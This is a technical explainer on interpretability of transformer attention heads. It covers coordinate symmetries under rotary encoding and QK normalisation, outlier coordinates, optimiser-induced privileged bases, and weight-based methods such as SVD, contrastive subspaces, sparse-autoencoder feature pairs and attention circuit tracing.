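For example, let M double the first coordinate of the key. The key becomes (6, 1) and the query becomes (1, 1), so the pair still contributes 7 at distance 0. But at distance 1 the query turns to (−1, 1), and the contribution is −5 instead of −1. Doubling both coordinates of the key preserves the contribution at every distance. At distance 1, for instance, the new query (1, 0.5) turns to (−0.5, 1), and its dot product with (6, 2) is still −1. Turning the query and key by the same extra angle also preserves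 the contribution. Mixing coordinates from two pairs does not, because the pairs turn at different speeds.

Each pair therefore keeps one rotation and one scaling (Bento, 2026, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*). A head with d dimensions has d/2 pairs, so its queries and keys have d free numbers instead of d², or 128 instead of 16,384 when d is 128. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that more freedom remains if several pairs turn at the same speed. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), these changes, together with any invertible matrix for the values and the reordering of heads, make up the whole symmetry of attention with RoPE.

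Some models rotate only part of each query and key. Microsoft's Phi-1 has 64 dimensions per head and rotates 32 of them. The other 32 can still mix freely with each other, which gives 32² = 1,024 free numbers. The rotated dimensions add 32 more, for a total of 1,056, compared with 4,096 in plain attention.

A single coordinate is still arbitrary. If we rotate the key (3, 1) and the query by 45 degrees, the key becomes (1.41, 2.83), so even which of its coordinates is larger depends on our choice. But no permitted change moves anything from one pair to another, and a pair adds the same amount to the score of two given tokens in every permitted coordinate system. Researchers can therefore study what a pair does, but not what one of its coordinates does by itself. The same pair also rotates at the same speed in every head, and in every other model with the same rotary settings, so comparing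 it across heads makes some sense.

### Recognising heads by their weights

Bento uses the remaining symmetry to predict what heads do without running the model. With RoPE, a head has a different QK matrix for each distance Δ, namely W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K. Bento's measure, ρ, records how far this matrix moves from its value at distance 0:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_QK(Δ) − W_QK(0)‖² / ‖W_QK(0)‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the longest text the model accepts. Every permitted change of coordinates leaves ρ the same. Heads that rely on slow pairs have a low ρ, because turning an arrow by 1/10,000 of a radian moves its tip by only 1/10,000 of its length, whereas turning it by 1 radian moves the tip almost the whole length.

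Induction heads should have a low ρ because they look for an earlier copy of the current token, however far back it is. Bento measured how strongly each head behaves like an induction head on repeated random sequences and compared the result with ρ.

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction | Lowest-ρ heads needed to include the ten strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | 14% |
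| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | 30% |

This is a good result for a number computed from weights alone, but it only narrows down which heads might be induction heads. In Mistral-7B, nearly a third of the heads remain candidates. Bento describes a low ρ as necessary for an induction head but not sufficient, because ρ measures what a head's weights allow, not what the head does on a text. The correlations support a tendency for induction heads to have a low ρ, but they don't prove that a low ρ is necessary. Also, adding the same amount to all of a destination token's scores can change ρ even though the attention weights stay the same.

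Bento also used ρ to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method that changes the rotation speeds so that a model can handle longer texts, but usually harms performance on short ones. Applying YaRN to every head of Mistral-7B raised the perplexity on 512 tokens from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half with the highest ρ raised it to 12.92. Bento reports no comparison with a random half, so the smaller increase might come just from changing fewer heads.

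### Normalised queries and keys

Some models also normalise each query and key before comparing them, which limits how large the scores can get. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, both from 2025, combine this with RoPE. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes the common form, in which the model divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. The query (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). Gains of 2 and 1 then turn this into (1.70, 1.13).

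The division depends only on the vector's length, which rotations preserve and stretches change. A head with division alone could therefore still use rotated coordinates but no longer stretched ones. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that every rotation is still allowed if the model uses a single gain for all coordinates.

Separate gains also remove most rotations. If we turn (3, 4) by 90 degrees to (−4, 3), normalise it and apply the gains, we get (−2.26, 0.85). Turning that back gives (0.85, 2.26) instead of (1.70, 1.13). In plain attention the keys could compensate for the difference, but here they go through their own normalisation and can compensate for very little. *KroQuant* (2026) tested several kinds of normalisation with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Plain division by the root mean square passed with an error of about 0.000002, while methods with a learned scale for each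 coordinate failed by a wide margin.

So where the gains differ, the query and key coordinates form a privileged basis, much as MLP neurons do. *QK-Normed MLA* notes that the heads in a layer usually share one set of gains, which makes a given coordinate somewhat comparable across heads. If training leaves the gains nearly equal, though, rotating the coordinates changes almost nothing.

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) shows that the normalisation also makes the score independent of the original lengths of the query and key, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In these models, a long query before normalisation therefore isn't a sign of stronger attention.

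### A few very large coordinates

Engineers who compress models have to deal with unusually large key coordinates. While a model writes, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and storing them at low precision saves space. Two bits can represent only four different numbers. Suppose a key is (50, 1, −1, 0.5). If the four numbers are evenly spaced from −1 to 50, they are −1, 16, 33 and 50, so the last three coordinates all round to −1 and the differences between them are lost. KIVI, a compression method from 2024, avoids this by giving each key coordinate its own scale, shared across many tokens. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, reports that KIVI's developers found such large coordinates in keys but not in values.

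Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, looked for the pattern in more models. They measured the size of each coordinate over a whole text and called a coordinate massive if its size exceeded five times the average for its head. Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, Gemma 1 and 2 and several other models with RoPE have massive coordinates in their queries and keys from the first layer on, in similar positions across heads. The values show no regular pattern, and neither do the queries and keys of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, which don't use RoPE.

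The agreement between heads is the most telling evidence, because RoPE connects a coordinate in one head with the same coordinate in another, which plain attention wouldn't do. The large coordinates also form two matching clusters, one in each half of the vector, as expected in software that pairs coordinates from the first half with coordinates from the second. The clusters look much the same before and after the rotation, so they must come from training rather than from the rotation itself.

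Jin and colleagues treat GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX as identical except for RoPE, but GPT-NeoX is also several times larger, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

A key's length within one pair of coordinates is still arbitrary, but the product of the key's and query's lengths in that pair is not. The queries are large in the same pairs as the keys, so the concentration is a property of the model rather than a result of arbitrary scaling.

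A pair's rotation speed also helps predict whether its keys will be large. Jonasson found that in Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at least 92 percent of the pairs with unusually large keys never complete a full turn within the longest text the model accepts. Only about 30 percent of all pairs are that slow. Barbero and colleagues had already found that queries and keys in Gemma 7B are largest in the slowest pairs, while the values have no comparable pattern.

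### Are the large coordinates meaningful?

Jin and colleagues argue that massive coordinates help a model understand its prompt, and matter less for recalling facts it learned in training. They replaced the largest coordinate of each query and key with an average while the model read its prompt. As a control, they replaced the smallest coordinates instead. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B in percent.

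| Task | Unchanged | Largest replaced | Smallest replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 4.0 | 77.4 |
| Finding a short passkey in a text | 100 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 95.4 | 11.0 | 95.4 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 |

The model clearly needs these coordinates, but I don't think the experiment shows what they represent. Guessing whether a review is positive or negative would be right half the time, so a score of 11 percent suggests that the model mostly stopped giving usable answers, which is a broader failure than misunderstanding the review. The control is also weak, because replacing a very large number with an average disturbs the vector far more than replacing a small one. A fairer control would change ordinary coordinates by the same amount.

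Jonasson closely studied one head in Phi-1, whose largest pair turns by about a third of a circle over 2,048 tokens. For nearly every token, the key points in about the same direction, and at short distances the pair lowers the score by about 35. Lowering all scores equally does not change the attention weights. But two of the more than 800 tokens, an end-of-text marker and the first line break, have keys that point towards the queries, so the pair raises their scores and both become attention sinks.

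The slow pair also lowers the scores of distant tokens more than those of nearby ones. Without it, this head's attention would spread to distant tokens at certain intervals, because the faster pairs repeatedly return to their starting angle.

So this pair has a function we can describe, but it carries almost no information about what most of the 800 tokens mean. Jonasson also found that larger pairs generally vary less in direction from token to token. A pair that is nearly the same for every token can't help a head tell tokens apart, so a pair's size is a poor guide to how much information it carries about their content. The details come from one head, though the angle between queries and keys in this pair is similar in many heads and layers of Phi-1.

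Barbero and colleagues assign broad roles to pairs according to their speed. In Gemma 7B, they found that heads that attend to the previous or current token rely on the fastest pairs. In the first layer's apostrophe head, fast pairs detect an apostrophe one token back, and Barbero and colleagues believe a band of slow pairs directs the head's attention to the start token when there is no apostrophe there.

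They suspect that slow pairs mainly carry content, and tested this by training models with 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 4.463 to 4.441. This fits their suggestion, since content matching doesn't need rotation, but the difference is small.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, tested the link between speed and role in Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3. Their prompts listed 256 people with their favourite colours and asked about one of them. They swapped blocks of the list and checked whether a head's attention followed the words to their new positions or stayed at the old ones. Heads whose attention followed the words mostly used slow pairs, while heads whose attention stayed at the old positions used moderately faster ones. At the fastest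 speeds, attention was spread almost evenly.

A researcher can therefore learn something from a pair's speed about the kind of matching it can support. But none of these experiments found a pair, let alone a single coordinate, that stands for a recognisable feature such as "plural noun".

### How an optimiser can favour the axes

Training could line features up with the axes even where the architecture doesn't favour those axes. Engineers usually train transformers with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately. It divides the step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move a fair distance.

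Adam's path depends on the axes in which the software stores the weights. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 0.1. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method, moves them in the proportion 3 to 0.1, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradients become 2.05 and 2.19, and Adam again steps in the direction (1, 1). In the original coordinates, that step is (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't move. SGD would take the same step in either set of coordinates.

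Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated whether trained models line up with the coordinate axes in practice. Tim Dettmers had found residual stream coordinates up to 20 times as large as any other, which is odd in a vector without a privileged basis. Elhage and her colleagues found 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates.

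They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers are far larger than the rest. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

Next they tested possible causes. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that works the same way in every rotated basis didn't remove the outliers. Limited numerical precision seemed an unlikely cause, because the trained model performed almost equally well after they rotated all its weights. When they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, the residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When every layer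 had a different rotation, the outliers nearly vanished. Adam was the most likely remaining cause, but they did not claim to have proved it.

A later experiment compared the optimisers on a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose more than 100 above that of a bell curve, while with SGD it stayed at the bell curve's level throughout training. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same prediction error. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the residual stream outliers in that model, but it is only one small model, and neither experiment measured queries, keys or values.

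Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) studied keys, queries and values more directly in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with Adam working in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16 percent. Rotating only the query or key weights did little harm, while rotating only the value weights did noticeably more.

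That result may not mean that value coordinates have special axes, because the harm seems to come from mixing residual stream coordinates. A row of W_V holds the weights that produce one value coordinate, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. When they rotated the weights only within each row, without mixing value coordinates, training suffered just as much. The experiment also measures how fast the model learns, not whether features line up with axes.

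Jin and colleagues saw no organised pattern in the queries and keys of OPT, which Meta trained without RoPE, using a variant of Adam. This doesn't rule out alignment with the coordinate axes. Nothing in Adam favours the same coordinate in every head, so a search for large coordinates in matching positions would miss alignment that differs from head to head. The same applies to the values. A direct test would compare the kurtosis of each head's values after training with Adam and with SGD, or insert a fixed random rotation inside each head during training.

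### Which coordinates are privileged in which models

The number of free choices in the table is for a head with 128 dimensions and its own keys.

| Design | Examples | Free numbers for queries and keys | What the architecture singles out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | GPT-2, OPT | 16,384 | Nothing |
| RoPE | Llama 2, Phi-3 | 128 | Pairs of coordinates |
| RoPE and normalisation with separate gains | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | Little beyond scale and sign | Single coordinates, where gains differ |

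Values have 16,384 free numbers in all three designs. Adam may still favour some of their axes, but so far the evidence doesn't show it. Interpreting a single value coordinate therefore requires evidence from the particular model.

The older claim that query and key coordinates have no special status is true of GPT-2, the model used in much of the early circuit work, but it is too strong for most models since. In a model with RoPE, it is legitimate to split an attention score into contributions from pairs of coordinates, and doing so can distinguish a head that tracks position from one that matches content. Finding out which content a head matches requires directions that combine many coordinates.

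## What can be read in place of single coordinates?

Researchers can read the QK and OV matrices, which stay the same whatever coordinates a head uses for its queries, keys and values. But the rows and columns of these matrices correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which are also arbitrary, so a single entry is no more meaningful than a single coordinate of a key. To interpret the matrices, researchers need meaningful directions in the residual stream. The main methods get these directions from the vocabulary, the matrices themselves, contrasting examples, or sparse autoencoders.

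### A table of tokens against tokens

The vocabulary is the simplest source of vectors, because the model has one for every token. If two tokens have the vectors a and b, then aᵀ W_QK b is the score the head gives to b when a is the destination and no layer has yet added anything to either vector. Calculating this for every pair produces a token-by-token table. The OV matrix gives a similar table, which shows how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. Neither table requires running the model on a text.

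Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, made such tables for GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion pairs per table, so they looked at the 50 largest entries for a few heads. The paired tokens shared a topic, a part of speech or a spelling pattern in some heads, and were linked by gender or geography in others. They picked these heads by hand, so the lists show that some heads can be read this way but not how many.

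The vocabulary also makes different models comparable. Dar and colleagues took two BERT models trained from different random weights and matched their layers by weight similarity. With the raw weights, the matches looked random. When they first multiplied the weights by each model's own token vectors, layers tended to match the layer at the same depth. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change a vector's dot product with a token's vector, because both vectors rotate together.

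In later layers, token vectors are a poor guide to what a head matches. By then the residual stream contains information that the initial token vectors lack, such as "the previous token was Anna". Dar and colleagues acknowledge that reading weights through the vocabulary doesn't rule out other factors. They also leave out biases and layer normalisation.

### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

To tell whether a head copies the tokens it attends to, we only need to know how much attending to each token raises that token's own logit. The diagonal of the OV table contains these numbers, and Elhage and colleagues proposed summarising them with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. If the OV table has a positive eigenvalue, attending to some mixture of tokens makes that same mixture more likely.

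The OV matrix of the toy head from the first section has the eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0. It doubles (1, 0, 1), the sum of "Anna" and "her", and leaves "her" unchanged. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If the model scores words with the same three vectors that it looks up, each diagonal entry is the amount that attending to a word adds to that word's own logit. These amounts are 2 for "Anna", 0 for "lost" and 1 for "her", so on the whole the head copies the words it attends to.

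The test takes little compute even for a large vocabulary. A head with 64 dimensions has an OV matrix of rank at most 64, so its table of 2.5 billion entries has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

But eigenvalues describe the tokens as a group, and individual tokens can be exceptions. A table with the rows (−1, −2) and (2, 3) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, which looks like perfect copying, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The test also gives equal weight to tokens the head never attends to.

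### Singular directions

Eigenvalues summarise a head in a few numbers, but researchers usually also want to split it into parts they can study separately. Dar and colleagues split each QK matrix into 64 simpler matrices, one for each coordinate of the queries and keys. These matrices depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates, because an equivalent head with other coordinates splits into 64 different matrices with the same sum.

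The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a split that doesn't depend on these coordinates. It writes the matrix as

W_QK = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are v₁, v₂ and so on. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are positive numbers in decreasing order. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 terms. The score between a destination token i and a source token j then becomes

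σ₁(u₁·x_i)(v₁·x_j) + σ₂(u₂·x_i)(v₂·x_j) + …

Each term multiplies the amount of one direction in the destination token by the amount of a partner direction in the source token.

The QK matrix of the toy head has two singular values, 4.58 and 2.45. The first pair of directions is (0, 0.45, 0.89) for the destination and (0.98, 0.20, 0.10) for the source. The second pair is (0.91, −0.37, 0.18) for the destination and (0, 0.45, −0.89) for the source. The table shows how much each pair contributes to the scores of "her".

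| Source token | First pair | Second pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4.0 | 0 | 4 |
| lost | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| her | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

"Her" attends to "Anna" entirely because of the first pair, whichever coordinate system we use for the queries and keys. If the singular values all differ, the split is unique, except that we can flip the signs of u and v together.

The singular directions of W_Q alone can differ between equivalent heads. Suppose W_Q has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W_K has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The QK matrix then has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and W_Q stretches every direction equally. Another head has the same QK matrix, but its W_Q has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and its W_K has the rows (3, 0) and (−3, 1). This W_Q stretches the direction (0.53, 0.85) more than any other. The singular directions of the QK matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for both heads.

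*Talking Heads* (2024) used SVD to study how GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M pass information from earlier to later layers, and describes this communication as taking place in low-rank subspaces. Still, singular directions needn't coincide with features. They have to be at right angles, whereas features in superposition overlap. If a head matches two features equally strongly, two singular values may be equal, and then SVD can't determine which of infinitely many pairs of directions to return. The decomposition also depends on lengths and angles in the residual stream. Rotating the stream preserves these, but stretching it doesn't. (Normalisation helps here. A model that divides each vector by its length would behave differently after most stretches, so lengths in its residual stream aren't arbitrary.)

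### Three dimensions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale*, applied SVD to attention heads in Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. They studied multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so 26 percent of the time, about as often as guessing.

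In the largest version, they found heads that attend from the last token to the letter of the correct answer and raise that letter's logit. On 1,024 questions, they collected each head's query at the last token and its keys at the four letters. They subtracted the average query and the average key, then applied SVD to all the vectors together. Three directions out of 128 captured 65 to 80 percent of the variation. With only these three dimensions, the heads identified the correct letter as well as before. The keys formed four clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the cluster of the correct answer.

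We should expect three dimensions for four labels, because the centres of four clusters add up to zero once we subtract their average, so they span at most three. The more informative result is that the heads didn't need the other 125 dimensions.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the answers or leaving out the introduction made no significant difference. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, attention computed from the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but lay closer to their average. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads barely attended to the numbers. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the subspace partly represents an item's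 place in the list and partly the particular letters. A subspace can therefore contain all the information a head uses on one kind of prompt without having the meaning those prompts suggest.

This method doesn't fully escape the problem of coordinates, because Lieberum and colleagues decomposed the queries and keys rather than the QK matrix. If we multiplied a head's keys by 10 and divided its queries by 10, the keys would dominate the variation, SVD would return different directions, and the figure of 65 to 80 percent would change. The performance comparisons are safer evidence, because they show that the three dimensions are enough on these questions, regardless of how Lieberum and colleagues chose them.

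### Finding a feature by contrast

Lee and colleagues look for directions that a query and a key use together. They choose a feature, such as belonging to the category "fruit", and compare keys that match the query on that feature with keys that don't.

In the simplest case, a query and a key each depend on two independent features. Let s and t be the values of the two features at the destination token, and let B₁ and B₂ be the matrices that turn them into the query. A₁ and A₂ do the same for keys. One key matches the query on the first feature, while the other has a different value s′. Both keys have the same value t′ of the second feature:

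q = B₁s + B₂t,  k⁺ = A₁s + A₂t′,  k⁻ = A₁s′ + A₂t′.

The method averages the matrix qk⁺ᵀ over many examples, averages qk⁻ᵀ in the same way, and subtracts the second average from the first. With E for the average, the result is

ΔC = E[q(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ] = B₁ E[s(s − s′)ᵀ] A₁ᵀ.

The second feature drops out on the key side because t′ is the same in both keys, and on the query side because t is independent of the first feature and averages to zero. Only the first feature remains, with its query directions in B₁ and its key directions in A₁.

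Suppose both features take the values 1 and −1, the query is (s, t) and the key is (2s, 3t). For keys that match the query on the first feature, the average matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). For keys that don't match, the rows are (−2, 0) and (0, 0). The difference, ΔC, has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), so the first feature takes up one dimension, the first axis in both spaces. In general, Lee and colleagues apply SVD to ΔC and count how many directions they need to capture 99 percent of the sum of its squared entries.

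The first tests of the method used small attention heads trained to match two known features. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each feature as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the head stored the features in superposition and the method no longer gave the right counts.

They then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. One group of prompts listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles, then asked for one category, and the researchers chose the three heads that most clearly attended to the items in that category. Each category took up one dimension, so five categories gave a five-dimensional subspace. They then took an item from the requested category and one from another, and swapped the parts of their keys that lay in this subspace. Much of the attention moved to the other item, far more than when they used a random five-dimensional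 subspace. Some attention stayed on the original item, so these heads also use something outside these five dimensions.

The other prompts listed nine objects, each in a labelled box, and asked which box held one of them. A model can find the right box by its place in the list or by the name of the object. Lee and colleagues found a subspace for each method, usually with 2 or 3 dimensions for the place and 9 or 10 for the name. Swapping the contents of either subspace between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

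They also used the two subspaces to split the scores. They projected the query onto the first subspace, projected what was left onto the second, and multiplied each projection by the keys. The two products and a remainder add up to the score. In the sentence they plot, a visible part of the scores belongs to neither subspace, but they give no average over many prompts. The size of the remainder is also hard to interpret, because it affects attention only where it differs between the boxes. The swaps are better evidence of how much the two subspaces explain.

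A change of coordinates can alter this division of the score, though not the number of dimensions of ΔC. Suppose the query is (2, 1), the key is (1, 3), and a feature's query direction is (1, 0). Projecting the query onto that direction gives (2, 0), which contributes 2 to the score of 5. In the second coordinate system from the earlier table, the query is (2, −1), the key is (4, 3), and the feature's direction is (1, −1). The projection is now (1.5, −1.5), which contributes only 1.5. Rotary encoding in Llama 3.1 and normalised queries and keys in Qwen3 rule out most changes of this kind, so the problem would be worse in a model like GPT-2.

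The method needs no training, so it takes little compute, but researchers must already suspect which feature a head uses. They must also find examples in which that feature varies while everything else stays the same on average.

### Scores as sums over pairs of features

Sparse autoencoders supply directions without anyone having to guess them first. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, train one on the residual stream at every layer. It writes the destination token's vector as f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … and the source token's vector as g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + …, where the u's and w's are now feature directions and the f's and g's say how active each feature is. (Each sum also has a constant term and an error term for whatever the autoencoder misses.) Multiplying out the score gives one term for every pair of features:

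Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (u_aᵀ W_QK w_b),

plus the terms that involve the constants and the errors. No term depends on the coordinates of the queries and keys.

Suppose the destination token has two features with activities 2 and 1, and the source token has two with activities 3 and 1. If the QK matrix weights the pair of first features by 1, the pair of second features by 2 and the mixed pairs by 0, the attention score is 2·3·1 + 1·1·2 = 8. The first pair contributes 6 and the second contributes 2.

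Kamath and colleagues found a case like this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, features for "Mary" at the destination match a feature for "the token after Mary" at the source. Independently, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. Pairs that mix the two kinds of feature contribute little. So these heads do more than "find the token after the last Mary", and Kamath and colleagues consider even two rules a great simplification, because many other feature pairs contribute too.

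### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Attribution graphs, the feature graphs that circuit-tracer builds for a single prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed, so they leave out why each head attended where it did. One example from Kamath and colleagues shows how much this can omit.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when "yellow" was changed to "red". An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" back to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Both received strong input from "banana" through other features. Those features differed somewhat between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain the opposite answers.

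Different heads carried the information in the two prompts. Kamath and colleagues call those that carried it in the yellow prompt concordance heads, and those that carried it in the red prompt discordance heads. Expanding the attention scores into pairs of features showed why the heads differed. Yellow at the destination and banana at the source raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. Red and banana had the opposite effect. So the comparison between the fruit and the colour takes place in the queries and keys, which the earlier graphs left out.

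Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a yellow feature and strengthening a red one, only where these heads computed their queries. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" required a stronger intervention. The same heads also responded differently to "18+5=23" and "18+6=23", so they seem to check more than the colours of fruit. The researchers say more work is needed to establish the range of properties these heads check.

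The eigenvalues of the QK matrices fit this account, since they tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. A head with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to attend to tokens whose vectors resemble the destination token's, while a head with mostly negative eigenvalues tends to avoid them. This check uses no features, so the result can't be an artefact of the sparse autoencoders.

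To connect these explanations to the rest of a graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each link. For a source feature with direction w and activity g, and a target feature with direction u and activity f, a head with attention weight A contributes

g · f · (uᵀ W_OV w) · A.

The OV matrix and the attention weight give the strength of the link between two features, and expanding the attention score explains the attention weight. If the features were many layers apart, information could take an enormous number of routes through the heads between them. Training an autoencoder at every layer avoids this because each link then crosses only one layer. The drawback is that features influence each other nonlinearly through the MLP blocks, and an explanation may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt it came from.

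If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, one head's score for that pair expands into 10,000 terms, and researchers have to hope that a few of them dominate. The expansion explains a single score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs that lowered those scores, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. Error terms can also hide part of the explanation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to an answer that had a "correct answer" feature, but error terms obscured how the model had computed that feature.

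An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the residual stream, including everything that a given head ignores. Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) instead trained dictionaries for the QK matrix itself. According to Kamath and colleagues, the training penalises the number of interacting feature pairs, using a mask learned together with the features. This directly encourages a short list of pairs, whereas Kamath and colleagues compute all the pairs and then sort them by size. But a dictionary built around one head's scores may not suit other heads or the MLP blocks, which makes it harder to use in a graph of the whole model.

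### Finding what made a head attend

Singular directions can also show which earlier components caused a head to attend to a token. The destination token's vector is the sum of what earlier components wrote. If one component wrote the vector o, it contributes σ₁(u₁·o)(v₁·x_j) to the score through the first singular pair, and summing such contributions over all components and singular pairs gives the score. The source token's vector can be split up in the same way.

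*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) applied this idea to the name task in GPT-2 small. The attention scores depended on many ordinary coordinates but only a few singular pairs. Tracing these pairs back usually led to a small set of earlier heads whose outputs were enough to explain where the later head attended.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace that cause a head to attend to a token. If those components had written nothing in that subspace, the head would not have attended to the token. Softmax makes these hard to find exactly, so they replace the attention weight with relative attention, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

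In the toy head, "Anna" has a score of 4 and the other tokens have scores of 1 and 0, so its relative attention is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Relative attention is also a sum over singular pairs. The first pair contributes 4 − (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 3.4 and the second contributes 0.1. Relative attention is always positive for a token that receives more than an equal share of the attention. For such a token, e^(score) is above the average of e^(score) across all tokens, and that average is never less than e^(average score), so the token's score is above average.

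The method picks the fewest singular pairs whose contributions add up to the full relative attention, and then the fewest earlier components that account for it within those pairs. Repeating this for the earlier heads traces a circuit for one prompt from a single forward pass. Franco and Crovella report that the subspaces were consistently small and that interventions in them changed the model's performance while barely changing the direction of the residual stream vectors. They also found signals that produce attention sinks, at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma 2 2B.

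Relative attention can give credit to components that had almost no effect on the attention weights. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and −5. The first token's relative attention is its score minus the average of the other two, or 5 − 0 = 5. If a component lowers the last score to −15, the first token's relative attention rises to 10, and the component gets credit for half of it. But the first token's attention weight stays at practically 50 percent, because the last token's weight was already close to zero.

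*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrects this in a new version called ACC++. It treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate, which gives about 9,200 candidates per token for a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small. ACC++ estimates each candidate's effect on the actual attention weight by averaging gradients over several steps, much as EAP-IG does. It then removes the candidates with the largest estimated effects one at a time, recalculating the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the connections in the circuit. Models with rotary encoding have a different QK matrix at each distance, so ACC++ moves the rotations into the token vectors, which lets it use one matrix per head.

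The table gives the average size of a circuit for one prompt. The components include heads, MLP blocks and the vectors that the model looks up.

| Task | Model | Components, first version | Components, ACC++ | Connections, first version | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Names | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Names | Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
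| Later years | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Pronouns | Gemma 2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |

Singular directions solve the problem of arbitrary coordinates and also reduce the number of flows that researchers have to examine. In Gemma 2, a circuit for the name task shrinks from about 7,000 connections to about 200, most of which carry information in a single singular direction. Franco and colleagues also report that their circuits overlap highly with those found by path patching, ACDC and similar methods.

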